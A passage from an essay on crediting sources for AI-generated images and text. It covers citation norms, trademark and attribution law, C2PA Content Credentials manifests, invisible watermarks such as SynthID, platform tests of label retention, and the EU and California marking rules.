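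The law professor Frye (2026) objects on different grounds in *Aspirational Attribution*, a response to Lemley and Ouellette (2025), who argue in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* that academic norms should require people who use AI to find and name the sources of its ideas. Frye thinks this is unworkable, since almost everything has been said before, and wants attribution to be voluntary. Frye suggests that people should assume any idea a model produces is conventional wisdom and belongs to nobody. Frye also sees no good evidence that rules against plagiarism lead scholars to produce more work.

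Frye's assumption suits the chatbot's remark that herons nest in colonies, but it fits less well when an idea has a known author. The legal scholar Geddes (2026) reports in *The New Art Forgers* that Anthropic's Claude, asked to describe the theory of contextual integrity, summarised it without naming Helen Nissenbaum, who developed it. This is a single anecdote, but privacy researchers know whose theory it is. Frye has a point about the evidence, because neither side has much. The Scratch study links personal credit to goodwill, but doesn't show that credit leads people to make more things.

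The romantic-author objection is much stronger against a complete trail than against a partial one. Berry accepts that universities rely on identifiable authors for hiring, peer review and research funding, and proposes a "living provenance" that would follow a text through its versions, much as Git does for code. Checking a claim also doesn't depend on any theory of authorship. A reader who wants to confirm the opening date of the new treatment works needs the water authority's page, no matter who wrote it or whether its author was original.

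In the sciences, according to the blog 4gravitons, academic citations mostly record priority, meaning who published an idea first, and nobody makes much effort to record who influenced whom. Yang-Mills theory is named after Yang and Mills because they published it. Wolfgang Pauli had apparently worked out most of it earlier but did not publish, and there is evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli about it. People who influenced a paper in conversation may appear in the acknowledgements, but hiring committees don't count those.

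This weakens the complaint that chatbots have broken a working system for tracking influence, but it may help Smith. If the rule is to cite whoever published first, the scholar should cite her whether or not her article influenced the model. Nobody has to trace anything through the model's parameters, because the scholar only has to find earlier work that says the same thing. Earp and colleagues suggest such a search, possibly with AI tools, and there is some reason to think it can succeed. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, AI research tools have found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure papers, and one of its authors has helped organise a systematic search of this kind for a website of open problems.

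Such a search will not find everyone, and it may miss people who are already cited too little. Radu and Rocher point out that research by women gets fewer citations than comparable research by men. They want researchers who use AI text to remain responsible for every claim and for naming the original authors.

### The legal right to be named

European copyright law generally gives authors a moral right to be credited for their work. US law has no equivalent general right, but a licence can require credit. Every Creative Commons licence does, for example, because more than 97% of licensors chose that condition when it was optional. If the watercolour has one of these licences and Ana's use needs the artist's permission, she has to name the artist.

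For many years American authors also used trademark law. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits a false designation of origin that is likely to confuse buyers. Passing off means selling your own product under someone else's name, while reverse passing off, which is much closer to plagiarism, means selling someone else's product under your own.

The Supreme Court largely closed this route in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let the copyright in a television series about the Second World War expire. Dastar edited the series and sold it on video as its own product without crediting Fox. The Court ruled that "origin" means the producer of the physical goods, not the author of the work they contain. Dastar had produced the tapes, so it had not misstated their origin.

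The Court reasoned that a permanent duty to name the author would work like a copyright that never expires, and that it would have no natural limit. Anyone who sold a copy of the film *Carmen Jones* might have to credit the studio, the author of the musical behind the film, the composer of the opera behind the musical, and the author of the novella behind the opera. The Court declined to require a "search for the source of the Nile and all its tributaries". It also noted that a seller could be liable for omitting the author's name or for using it in a way that implied endorsement.

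Geddes applies this to AI with the example of the artist Yayoi Kusama. If someone generates a picture in Kusama's style and sells it as a genuine Kusama, she probably has a legal claim. If they sell it under their own name, or with no name, she can't claim reverse passing off.

Geddes proposes a narrow right of attribution that applies only to AI. Developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works from their training data in the metadata of each output. People could still imitate a style, with or without AI. Geddes does not want Congress to overturn *Dastar* instead, because the Lanham Act protects only artists whom buyers already recognise, and powerful rights holders could use a broader version to threaten anyone with a similar style.

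The best example is a model that a user called 5you trained only on drawings by the late illustrator Kim Jung Gi. According to Geddes, Gi has two competing interests: he should not appear to be the author of the model's pictures, but viewers should know that they came from his work. A short notice could say that the model learned from Gi's drawings and that he did not endorse the result. This would probably also address the Court's concern about implied endorsement.

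The proposal is much weaker for a model trained on billions of works. Every output would carry the same enormous list, so the list wouldn't help identify the sources of any one picture. Open-source software already has this problem, with credit notices that can run to tens of thousands of pages. Geddes considers having developers name only people whose work makes up more than half of the training data, but notes that this would leave out someone like Nissenbaum, whose writing is a tiny part of the data and yet the whole basis of one answer. Geddes therefore prefers naming the sources of each output, which for training works depends on methods still in development. The fallback is a published summary of the training data, which the EU's AI Act already requires from providers of general-purpose models.

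Because the right covers only training data, it would also not help the artist whose watercolour Ana uploaded. That artist would have to rely on a licence, on Ana's goodwill, or on copyright if the poster is similar enough to the painting.

Lemley and Ouellette disagree with Geddes about whether the law should be involved at all. They argue that copyright infringement, plagiarism and poor scholarly practice, such as failing to read the relevant literature, each need their own remedy, and that plagiarism is a matter for academic norms and sanctions. Geddes replies in effect that such norms work through shame. French chefs who use a colleague's recipe without credit lose status and access to other chefs' recipes, but nobody can shame a machine. A university can still discipline the scholar who publishes the machine's paragraph, if the scholar had some realistic way to find Smith. Academic sanctions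 do not reach the company that decided what its chatbot would record and display.

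## Recording prompts, reference images and remixes in the file

A company can keep the trail in a database while people stay on its own site, but when Ana downloads her poster and Ben opens it in another program, the record has to travel with the picture. Content Credentials, C2PA's open standard, store signed records inside the file.

The standard has a place for nearly everything in Ana's generation recipe. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the main guidance for AI generators, came out in July and includes sample entries for prompts, reference images and settings. Most of these entries are optional, though, and a valid record can leave out every source.

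### How software builds and signs the record

The smallest unit is an assertion, a single statement about the file, such as the time a generator created it or the text of the prompt. When the user exports the file, the software writes a claim that lists each assertion with its hash, then signs the claim with a private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest. Each program that later signs the file adds its own manifest, so a file with a long history can contain many.

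A hash is a short number that software calculates from data of any length. Changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different number. SHA-256, the hash function that C2PA recommends, is designed to make it practically impossible to find two files with the same hash.

One assertion in every standard manifest contains a hash of the file itself, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The manifest sits inside that same file, so the software has to leave the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation. Otherwise, writing the hash into the file would change the hash. The January 2026 edition of the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), has an example in which the manifest starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. The calculation is then:

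h = SHA-256(bytes 0 to 9,959, followed by bytes 14,173 to the end)

For formats such as JPEG and PNG, C2PA recommends hashing the file's named internal blocks instead of ranges of bytes, but the principle is the same.

To check the file, a program repeats these calculations. If someone has repainted the heron, h no longer matches. If someone has rewritten the prompt in the record, the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. They could replace the hash in the claim too, but then the signature would fail, and they can't make a new signature in the original signer's name without the private key.

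C2PA advises people to read each entry as something the signer asserts. The signer is usually a program or a device, not a person. Since version 2.0 of the standard, from January 2024, the default list of trusted certificates covers hardware and software, and C2PA has removed the fields that identified the people involved. This is awkward for a remix history, which needs to record who made each version. The separate Creator Assertions Working Group has defined an identity assertion that lets a person or organisation add their own signature. Without one, Ana's manifest would identify only the app.

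The claim also separates statements that the signer stands behind ("created" assertions) from statements that it only passes on ("gathered" assertions). *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that publishes open-source tools for the standard, classifies information that a person typed as gathered. So if Ana enters the watercolour artist's name, the app can include it without vouching for it. The group's toolkit treats everything except the file's hash as gathered by default, so a developer who wants the company to stand behind the logged seed and prompt has to change that setting.

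### The first action and the three kinds of ingredient

Every standard manifest includes a list of actions, which must start with either "created" or "opened". "Created" means the software made something new, as when a generator turns a prompt into a picture. "Opened" means it started from an existing file.

Actions can also include a source type, a code from a list kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry. One code is for media that a trained model generated, another is for existing media that someone altered with a model, and a third is for edits that a person made with ordinary tools. The first code assumes that no existing picture was a primary input, so a developer has to decide whether it still applies to an image generated with a strong style reference.

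Each earlier file or input is an ingredient, and the manifest gives its relationship to the new file. There are three:

| Relationship | Meaning | Action it needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| parentOf | The new file is a changed version of this one | Opened | Ana's poster, in Ben's file |
| componentOf | This is one of the parts of the new file | Placed | A sponsor's logo, if Ana pasted one into a corner |
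| inputTo | A process such as an AI model took this in while making the file | None | The prompt, the seed and the watercolour |

A manifest can have at most one parent, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients*, whereas a merge in Git lists both parents. Someone who combines two posters in equal parts has to choose one as the parent, or start a new file and list both as components.

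C2PA describes inputTo ingredients as context for the output, not as material the output derives from. PROV-DM makes a similar distinction between using something and deriving from it. The inputTo label suits a seed or a prompt well. For the watercolour it is cautious, because the entry shows that the model received the painting but not how much of it carried over into the poster. If the poster were a near copy, the artist could reasonably object that "input" understates what happened, but the software can't reliably judge this when it signs the file.

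### Ana's poster as a manifest

Suppose Ana generates, repairs and typesets the poster in a single app that signs the file once, on export. C2PA recommends signing at milestones like this and as rarely as possible, because signing takes time and every extra manifest makes the file harder to check.

This is roughly what a full record would contain, with invented times and settings:

| Entry | What it holds |
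| --- | --- |
| Action: created | 14:30, the app's name and version, source type "trained algorithmic media" |
| AI disclosure | Model type (diffusion), model name, a web identifier, and "prompt guided" as the level of human oversight |
| Action: edited | 14:42, source type for AI changes to existing media, and the region: a rectangle starting 70% across and 75% down, 22% wide and 15% high, with the note "boat replaced with reeds" |
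| Action: added text | 15:05, source type "human edits", with the note "title and date" |
| Input: Ana's prompt | A heron over a river at dusk with lanterns on the water |
| Input: rewritten prompt | The longer text that the image model received |
| Input: reference image | The watercolour's title, a small preview, and the note "style reference" |
| Input: settings | Seed 418302, 50 steps, guidance scale 7.5 (how closely the picture follows the prompt), style strength 0.6 |
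| Inputs for the repair | The prompt for the reeds, the outline of the region, and a new seed |
| Hard binding | The hash of the finished poster |

A real manifest is a binary structure with long codes and a hash beside every internal reference. C2PA also defines a readable version, but its *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* describes this version as a view derived from the manifest that can't be verified on its own.

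The prompt takes two entries because many services rewrite the user's prompt. C2PA's sample prompt entry holds the text sent to the diffusion model, which in Ana's case would be the rewritten version. An app that stored only that version would attribute to Ana a description she never wrote, and one that stored only her words would lose whatever the rewriter added. The standard allows more than one prompt, so the app can keep both.

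The poster also comes from two generations, each with its own prompt and seed. An inputTo ingredient doesn't have to belong to any action, so an app could list three prompts and two seeds without showing which go together. An action can list the ingredients it worked on, and Ana's app should use that list to connect the reeds to their seed.

#### The region

C2PA calls the marked area a region of interest. In its July example, someone used AI to remove a tree from a photo. The entry gives a rectangle's corner, width (415 pixels) and height (390 pixels), and a viewing program can draw that rectangle over the picture. A polygon works for irregular shapes. Percentages are better than pixels if someone may resize the file. In other media, a region can be a stretch of time, a range of frames or a run of paragraphs, so a songwriter could mark the four seconds in which AI replaced a vocal phrase.

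Regions are optional because some editing tools don't work on clearly defined areas. If a model redraws the whole poster to change one corner, a rectangle around that corner would be misleading, so the app should leave the region out or mark the whole picture.

#### The watercolour

The sample reference image in C2PA's July paper is also a watercolour. It has its own manifest, which the generator has to link to. A viewer could then go from Ana's poster to the painting's record and perhaps to the artist's signature.

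The painting's record might also include the artist's wishes. An assertion from the Creator Assertions Working Group lets owners allow or refuse four uses of a file, including its use as input to a trained model. Refusing that use, which is separate from refusing use as training data, would apply to Ana's upload. Her app could read the refusal and warn her before generating anything.

Most paintings that people upload today probably have no such record. The app then has a title, which the specification allows it to take from the file name, so the entry for the artist's work could read "IMG_2041.jpg". The entry also has fields for a free-text description and a web address with more information. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the May 2025 edition of the specification, warns that this address is not an authenticated link to the ingredient. A curious viewer would still want a link to the artist's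 page, so the app should ask Ana for one when it asks who painted the picture.

### Ben's remix as a second manifest

Ben opens the poster in his own generator, asks for a winter version and exports the result. His app signs a new manifest:

| Entry | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| Action: opened | A link to the parent ingredient |
| Action: edited | The time, the generator, the source type for AI changes to existing media, and no region because the whole scene changed |
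| Parent: Ana's poster | Its title, a preview, hashed links to Ana's manifest and its signature, and the result of checking them |
| Input: Ben's prompt | A winter version with snow on the banks |
| Input: settings | Ben's seed, steps and guidance scale |
| Hard binding | The hash of Ben's picture |

Ben's app also copies Ana's whole manifest into the file, next to the new one. The data inside it comes along too. If Ana's app embedded her prompt, the prompt will be in Ben's file and in every later remix that keeps the record, unless someone removes it. (An app can store a link and a hash instead, which keeps the file smaller.)

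A program that checks Ben's picture starts with the last manifest. It recalculates the file's hash, checks the signature of Ben's app and follows the parent link. Then it hashes Ana's manifest and compares the result with the hash in Ben's entry. If the hashes match, the program can read Ana's list of inputs and find the watercolour, which Ben never saw.

The check on Ana's half is weaker than the check on Ben's, however. Her manifest includes the hash of her poster, but Ben's file no longer contains her pixels, so the program can't repeat that calculation. It can confirm that nobody has changed Ana's record, but it relies on Ben's app to have checked that the record matched the picture Ben opened. This is why the specification requires an app to check an ingredient's manifest when it imports the file, and to store the result. The Content Authenticity Initiative notes that a file with a valid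 record may have an ingredient with an invalid one, and the reverse.

#### Parent or input?

The link between the two pictures depends on how the developer of Ben's software chose to log it. Many generators accept a picture and an instruction and then redraw everything. The developer could log this as opening and editing Ana's poster, with the poster as the parent (parentOf), or as creating a new picture, with the poster as a reference image (inputTo). Both definitions seem to fit.

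The difference matters for following a remix history, because in the second version Ben's picture has no parent and a program that lists earlier versions would show none. Ana's poster would appear only among the inputs, alongside the seed. A sensible rule is to go by what the user set out to do. The poster is the parent if Ben started from it in order to change it, and an input if he borrowed its colours for a picture of a railway station. Software can usually tell from the interface, since "edit this picture" and "use as style" tend to be different buttons, but in a chat window it may have to guess.

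#### The heron paragraph

Version 2.3 of the specification added support for plain text files, so the chatbot's paragraph could have a manifest too. The user's question, the search query and the two web pages would be inputTo ingredients. Each page's entry can mark the relevant passage, such as the lines with the nest count.

Connecting each page to the right sentence is harder. An action can hold both a region of the output and a list of ingredients, so a developer could write a separate action for every sentence. This seems clumsy, and other programs might not be able to display it. C2PA's July examples mark which paragraphs were written by AI, but they don't connect them to sources. A manifest is better suited to listing the pages the chatbot read than to showing which of them support each claim.

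### What a valid record can leave out

The manifests above are close to the best case. The manifest for a fully generated picture needs only a "created" action with the time, the tool and a source type, plus the hash of the file. If Ana's app recorded only that, the file would pass every check but contain no trace of the watercolour. The only mandatory field in the AI disclosure is the model type, so an app could enter "diffusion" and nothing else.

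C2PA's July paper recommends listing the reference image and the other inputs, but this is guidance, and the specification takes precedence. C2PA (2025) also notes that it defines what tools must produce and check, but not how companies implement this.

A manifest can include a flag meaning that no actions took place other than those listed, and since version 2.3 C2PA has recommended that every list of actions state whether this is so. But the flag covers only actions, and an inputTo ingredient doesn't have to be linked to an action. As the rules are written, Ana's app could apparently declare its list of actions complete and still omit the watercolour. A developer who wants the flag to mean more should attach every input to the action that used it.

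#### Inputs with no record of their own

When a checking program reaches an ingredient without a manifest, it records "unknown provenance" and carries on. It couldn't sensibly treat this as an error, because prompts and seeds never have manifests. But this gives a typed prompt the same status as an artist's painting without a manifest, so a viewer who sees "unknown" beside both might not realise that the painting is somebody's work.

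C2PA's July paper also tells the app to give a source type for a reference image that has no record. The app may be unable to determine the type, since a JPEG of a watercolour could be a scan of a painting on paper or the output of another generator. Ana may know, and an app that asks about the artist's name could ask about this at the same time. If nobody knows, a guess could put a false statement into a signed file.

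#### Missing branches

Software normally has to copy an ingredient's manifests into the new file, but the specification makes an exception when the user chooses otherwise or the app is configured not to. One reason to leave manifests out is size, since after twenty remixes they could take up more space than the picture. C2PA's July paper describes apps that prune or summarise a branch of the history, and lets them keep one detail about what they removed, its source type.

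In Ben's file, the entry for Ana's poster would then contain only a title and the code for AI-generated media, with nothing about the watercolour. Anyone who cares about credit would rather keep the source trail than that code. The entry would also look the same as one for an AI picture that never had a record, because the standard uses the same field for both. An app that has to save space could prune the seeds and settings first and keep the entries for other people's works.

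#### The training set

An inputTo ingredient can also point to the dataset used to train the model. The app includes hashes of the dataset's folders, which C2PA presents as a verifiable connection between the picture and the training data. Someone who already has the dataset could use the hashes to confirm that it is the one in the record, but they would still have to trust the signer that the model was trained on it.

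Such an entry would be identical for every picture from the same model, as a list of all the training works would be. If the company keeps the dataset private, outsiders can't learn what is in it. The specification recommends attaching the dataset's own manifest, with directions to the files, which would at least let artists search for their work. Even with the manifest, the entry wouldn't show which pictures mattered to Ana's poster.

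### What tools write in practice

OpenAI says that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service carry Content Credentials and an invisible watermark. For an image with Content Credentials, OpenAI's checking service reports the issuer, model and time of generation. The only other fields are the type of signal, whether the service detected OpenAI's credentials, and the state of the manifest (trusted, valid, invalid or not present). There is no field for a prompt, a reference image, an edited region or a parent. The reply is only a summary, so the manifest may contain more, but someone who relies on the service would learn nothing about the watercolour even if Ana's app had recorded it.

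The service reports credentials as detected only if the manifest comes from OpenAI, passes the checks and includes an AI-generation action. Suppose Ana made a picture with OpenAI's generator and Ben remixed it with another company's. Ben's file would have the other company's manifest on top and Ana's underneath. OpenAI's documentation lists a third-party manifest among the cases that return "not detected", so the service would probably miss Ana's picture. A general manifest reader would work better here because it follows the parent links.

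Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that the record can also be lost inside ChatGPT. In *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reports that a picture uploaded with valid credentials had only the basic image data inside the chat. If uploads generally work that way, and Ben used ChatGPT, his generator would receive Ana's poster with no manifest to link to. In *C2PA not working on ChatGPT Images*, another user, Hamza_Javed, found no credentials on newly generated pictures. A reply said that credentials should be present, and that a gradual rollout, the export step or later stripping might explain why they were missing. These are single reports and the behaviour may have changed since, but they are a good reason to test the whole path from upload to download, not just the generator.

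Google and Adobe also attach Content Credentials to pictures from their own generators. Their contents can differ between products and versions, so a developer who plans to rely on them should export a test picture made with a reference image and check in a manifest reader whether the reference appears.

#### Open-source tools

Some open-source image tools have saved the prompt and settings in the image file for years, mostly so that users can repeat their own results. The Stable Diffusion web UI by the developer AUTOMATIC1111 writes the prompt, seed, number of steps, guidance scale and model name into the file's text fields. ComfyUI, in which users build an image pipeline by connecting boxes on a canvas, saves the whole pipeline. Dragging the finished picture back onto the canvas restores the pipeline with all its settings.

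Someone who wants to learn from a picture will find this much more useful than a label with the issuer and the time. It does less for the artist of the watercolour, because a ComfyUI workflow refers to a reference image by its file name. A stranger who opens Ana's workflow would see that she loaded "watercolour.png" but wouldn't have the picture or the artist's name. The text fields are also unsigned, so anyone can edit them without leaving a trace.

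An open-source developer could combine the two approaches fairly easily. The standard allows custom assertions, so their app could store the whole workflow in one, next to a standard ingredient entry for each reference image. Programs that didn't recognise the workflow would ignore it but could still read the ingredients.

#### Remix buttons

Generation sites can let people remix a picture with one click, and the kind of history this leaves depends on what the button copies. On Civitai, a site where people share image models and pictures, the remix button loads a picture's prompt and settings into the visitor's own generator. The new picture shares these with the old one but uses none of its pixels. In C2PA's terms, the old picture is hardly a parent, because the software never opened it. The closest match would be an inputTo entry for the borrowed prompt.

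Artbreeder, which began in 2018 as Ganbreeder, let users make new pictures by crossing existing ones. The site kept the lineage, so a visitor could look up a picture's ancestors. A cross has two parents, and a single manifest can't record both with parentOf. Artbreeder could record both because it designed its own database, as Scratch did for its projects.

A link in a site's database is reliable while the site runs and the picture stays there. A downloaded picture loses the link unless the site also writes it into the file. A site that already records the parent of every remix has done the hard part, and could add a "parentOf" entry to the file whenever a user exports a picture.

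## Keeping the record attached when the file is shared

Suppose Ana's app saves her poster with a manifest that names the watercolour. The festival posts the poster on a social platform, and Ben saves it from there and opens it in his generator. His app can link to Ana's manifest only if the file still contains it, and most ordinary ways of sharing a picture remove it.

### How sharing removes the manifest

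When someone takes a screenshot, their phone saves the pixels on the display as a new file. It doesn't read Ana's file to do this, so it doesn't copy the file's manifest.

Uploading a picture usually removes the record too. The platform decodes the picture into pixels, resizes it, compresses it again and writes new files for different screens. Those files contain only what the platform's engineers chose to include. Many platforms leave metadata out on purpose, partly to save space and partly because it can reveal where someone took a photo.

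Copying the manifest into the new file would not be enough. The manifest contains a hash of the original file, and the recompressed file has different bytes, so a checking program would report a mismatch. To keep the trail valid, the platform would have to check Ana's manifest and then sign a new one that lists her file as the parent, as Ben's app does. C2PA alone cannot compel a platform to do this because, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out, it is an industry effort and not a government standard.

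A viewer can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats credentials as evidence when they are present but draws no conclusion from their absence.

### What platforms kept in tests

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any notice. It read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of these platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee, so unfamiliarity with the standard can't explain the result.

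Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested how often platforms label AI content. It made 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms, and 169 were labelled. In a further test by Indicator in 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of its AI posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The result depended on the tool that made the file, the platform and the device used for the upload.

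The newest test is from September. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, generated 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten AI tools. They uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for labels a day later:

- Instagram labelled 14 of 17.
- TikTok labelled 10 of 17.
- X labelled 7 of 17.
- YouTube, which took only the videos, labelled 5 of 8.

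That makes 36 of 59, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files had signals that free tools could detect. Some of the misses are hard to explain. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, yet it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, which had valid credentials. Instagram and X labelled both.

Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% between the two 2026 tests may reflect better detection, but the researchers also used different tools and far fewer files. Platforms label AI-generated posts by ordinary users less often than test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes among posts they found with keywords such as "war" and "flood", and only 14 had a platform label.

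The team also downloaded its own posts to see what was left in the files. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools can detect, which were presumably the watermarks. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, and YouTube did so for some.

Such a label can't replace Ana's manifest, because the entry for the watercolour is gone.

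### How a watermark stores a few bits

A watermark can survive an upload because it is part of the picture or text itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID has watermarks for images, audio, video and text.

SynthID's image version uses two neural networks. One makes tiny changes to pixel values across the whole picture, and the other learns to detect them. In training methods of this kind, developers compress, crop and resize the pictures between the two steps, so the first network learns to make changes that survive ordinary handling. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security in generative AI, lists more than 99% robustness to common edits for SynthID's image version. It also warns that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the model.

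Making a watermark more likely to survive sharing reduces the detail it can carry. Its capacity is measured in bits, or yes-or-no digits, and *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ values. Several schemes in the survey hold one bit, which is enough to show that the mark is there. StegaStamp, a research system built to survive printing and photographing, holds about 100. The survey describes SynthID only as "multi-bit".

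For comparison, the sample manifest in C2PA's specification is 4,213 bytes, or 33,704 bits. At eight bits per character, 100 bits would hold "A heron over", the first twelve characters of Ana's prompt.

#### Watermarks in text

Text has no pixels to adjust, so developers hide the signal in the choice of words. In one widely studied method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half before it picks each token. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The split changes all the time, so readers notice nothing. A detector with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens. If *G* of *T* tokens are green, it calculates

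z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce. With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2, and unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 50,000 tries. With 13 out of 20, the share is the same but z is only 1.3, and unmarked text would do as well about 13% of the time.

SynthID's text version instead draws several candidate tokens according to the model's own likelihoods. The key and the preceding words determine each candidate's scores, and higher-scoring candidates advance through knockout rounds until one is left. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens score higher than chance, which still requires a fairly long text.

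The chatbot's paragraph about herons is hard to watermark because it is short and much of it is a nest count, a date and names, where the model had little choice of words. If the watermark is detectable, though, it survives when a reader pastes the answer into a plain text field, while both citation links are lost. Anyone who checks the pasted text could learn that a chatbot wrote it, but not where the nest count came from.

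### From a watermark back to the full record

A watermark that is too small to hold the manifest can hold a number that identifies it. C2PA calls this a soft binding, in contrast to the hard binding, which is the hash of the exact file. For Ana's poster it could work like this:

1. Ana's app picks a random number and adds it to the finished picture as a watermark. This has to come before the hash, because the watermark changes the pixels.
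2. The app signs the manifest, puts it in the file and stores a copy in an online database under that number.
3. The festival's platform removes the manifest from the file.
4. Ben's app detects the watermark, looks up the number and receives Ana's manifest.
5. His app lists her poster as the parent of his new picture, with a link to the recovered record.

Even if half of a 100-bit watermark went on correcting reading errors, the remaining 50 bits would allow about a quadrillion different numbers.

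A fingerprint does a similar job without changing the picture. The software calculates it from the picture's appearance, for example by shrinking the picture to a small grid and noting which cells are brighter than their neighbours. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint barely changes when a platform recompresses the file, so the database can still return the closest match. Two similar pictures may match by mistake, so a person should confirm the result.

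Fingerprints also work for pictures that nobody has watermarked. If the artist had registered the watercolour in a fingerprint database, Ana's app could have found its title and the artist's name when she uploaded the file, and recorded those instead of "IMG_2041.jpg".

A recovered record is weaker evidence than an attached one. The signature still shows that nobody has altered Ana's manifest, but Ben's copy of the picture no longer matches the hash in the manifest. Only the watermark or fingerprint connects the two, so his app should show him the manifest's preview next to the picture. Someone also has to run the database for as long as the record matters, and the checking program has to search the right one.

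### What changed in 2026

OpenAI began adding SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to its images alongside Content Credentials in May, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The Next Web reported in *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* that this was the first time a major rival had put Google's watermark into its outputs. OpenAI reasoned that metadata can hold more detail, while a watermark can remain after the metadata is gone. It added SynthID to supported audio in July.

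OpenAI presents the watermark as a sign that its tools encoded the image. It does not mention a stored manifest that the watermark leads to, so this is not yet the recovery system described above. When the company's public checker finds no signal in a file, the result is inconclusive, because the signal may have been lost.

On 5 October, OpenAI said it was extending this work to text in the EU. Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with a version of SynthID, first in future models and later in earlier ones, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. The magazine expected both companies to mark text worldwide, but OpenAI's update mentions only the EU. Google already marks text that developers generate with Gemini, though its staff don't always seem to know this. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, a reply confirming the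 watermark corrects an earlier reply that had denied it.

#### The EU's marking duty

The main reason for this activity is Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which since August has required AI output to be marked in a machine-readable format. It covers audio, images, video and text, and since 2 December it has also applied to systems that were already on the market. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

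The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads the article. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities will probably follow them. Several points matter for a source trail:

- Providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain with the content's origin and modifications.
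- A provider must also offer a way to detect its marks. Marking alone is not enough.
- Spelling correction, translation, minor cropping and similar edits need no mark. Adding or removing objects in a way that changes a picture's meaning does.
- Source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, are outside the duty.
- Platforms that only distribute other people's content have no duty under the article to keep the marks. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to do so.

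The last point leaves a gap where the tests found most of the losses. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one measure that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the law doesn't require it.

Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) and the AI Board judged the code adequate, and by 18 November it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

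IPTC (2026), the news-industry body that maintains the source-type codes, summarizes the technical commitments. Signatories use digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that currently fits the metadata description. Fingerprinting and logging, which need a registry, are optional, as is more detailed information about a work's origin. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection systems work together, so that fact-checkers no longer have to upload a picture to each company's checker.

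Signatories agree to keep any recognisable metadata marks on files that users give their systems, as far as technically feasible, which could directly help preserve remix histories. One user of OpenAI's forum reported that ChatGPT discarded the credentials of uploaded pictures. If it still does, that would be hard to reconcile with the commitment. But a company could keep the marks on Ana's poster without keeping her list of ingredients, because a simple "AI-generated" entry is a mark too.

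#### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and audio, but not text. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. The legislature moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. A provider must include a hidden disclosure with its name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free detection tool.

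An amendment signed in October 2025 requires large online platforms to let users inspect the provenance data in a file, and bars them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible. These duties start on 1 January 2027, not "from next year" as the Post reported at the time. If platforms comply, the Post's test should then give a very different result in California.

The platform duty is stronger than anything in the EU's marking rules, but it covers only "system provenance data", which mainly means information about the content's authenticity and the device or service that made it. A record entry that lists an artist's watercolour as a source may not qualify.

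#### Which questions the rules answer

| Rule | Which tool? | What inputs? | Which earlier versions? | Which training works? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU marking duty | That AI was involved, and usually the provider | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Only if the provider adds optional metadata | Partly, when an input already has marks | No |
| California's act | Provider, system, version and time | No | No | No |

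A generator can therefore comply with all of these rules without naming any sources. The rules still help indirectly by pushing companies to build signing, watermarking and detection systems. A company that already signs a manifest for every picture can add the reference images to it with little extra work.

### What a record can expose

A system that can trace a picture to its sources may also trace it to the person who made it. WITNESS, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, warned in its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* that tools for proving the origin of media could also be used for surveillance. Someone who publishes a satirical picture of a dictator, or disguises a witness's face with AI, may be in danger if the file identifies them. If platforms and newsrooms come to distrust files without credentials, people who leave credentials out for safety may also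 find it harder to be taken seriously.

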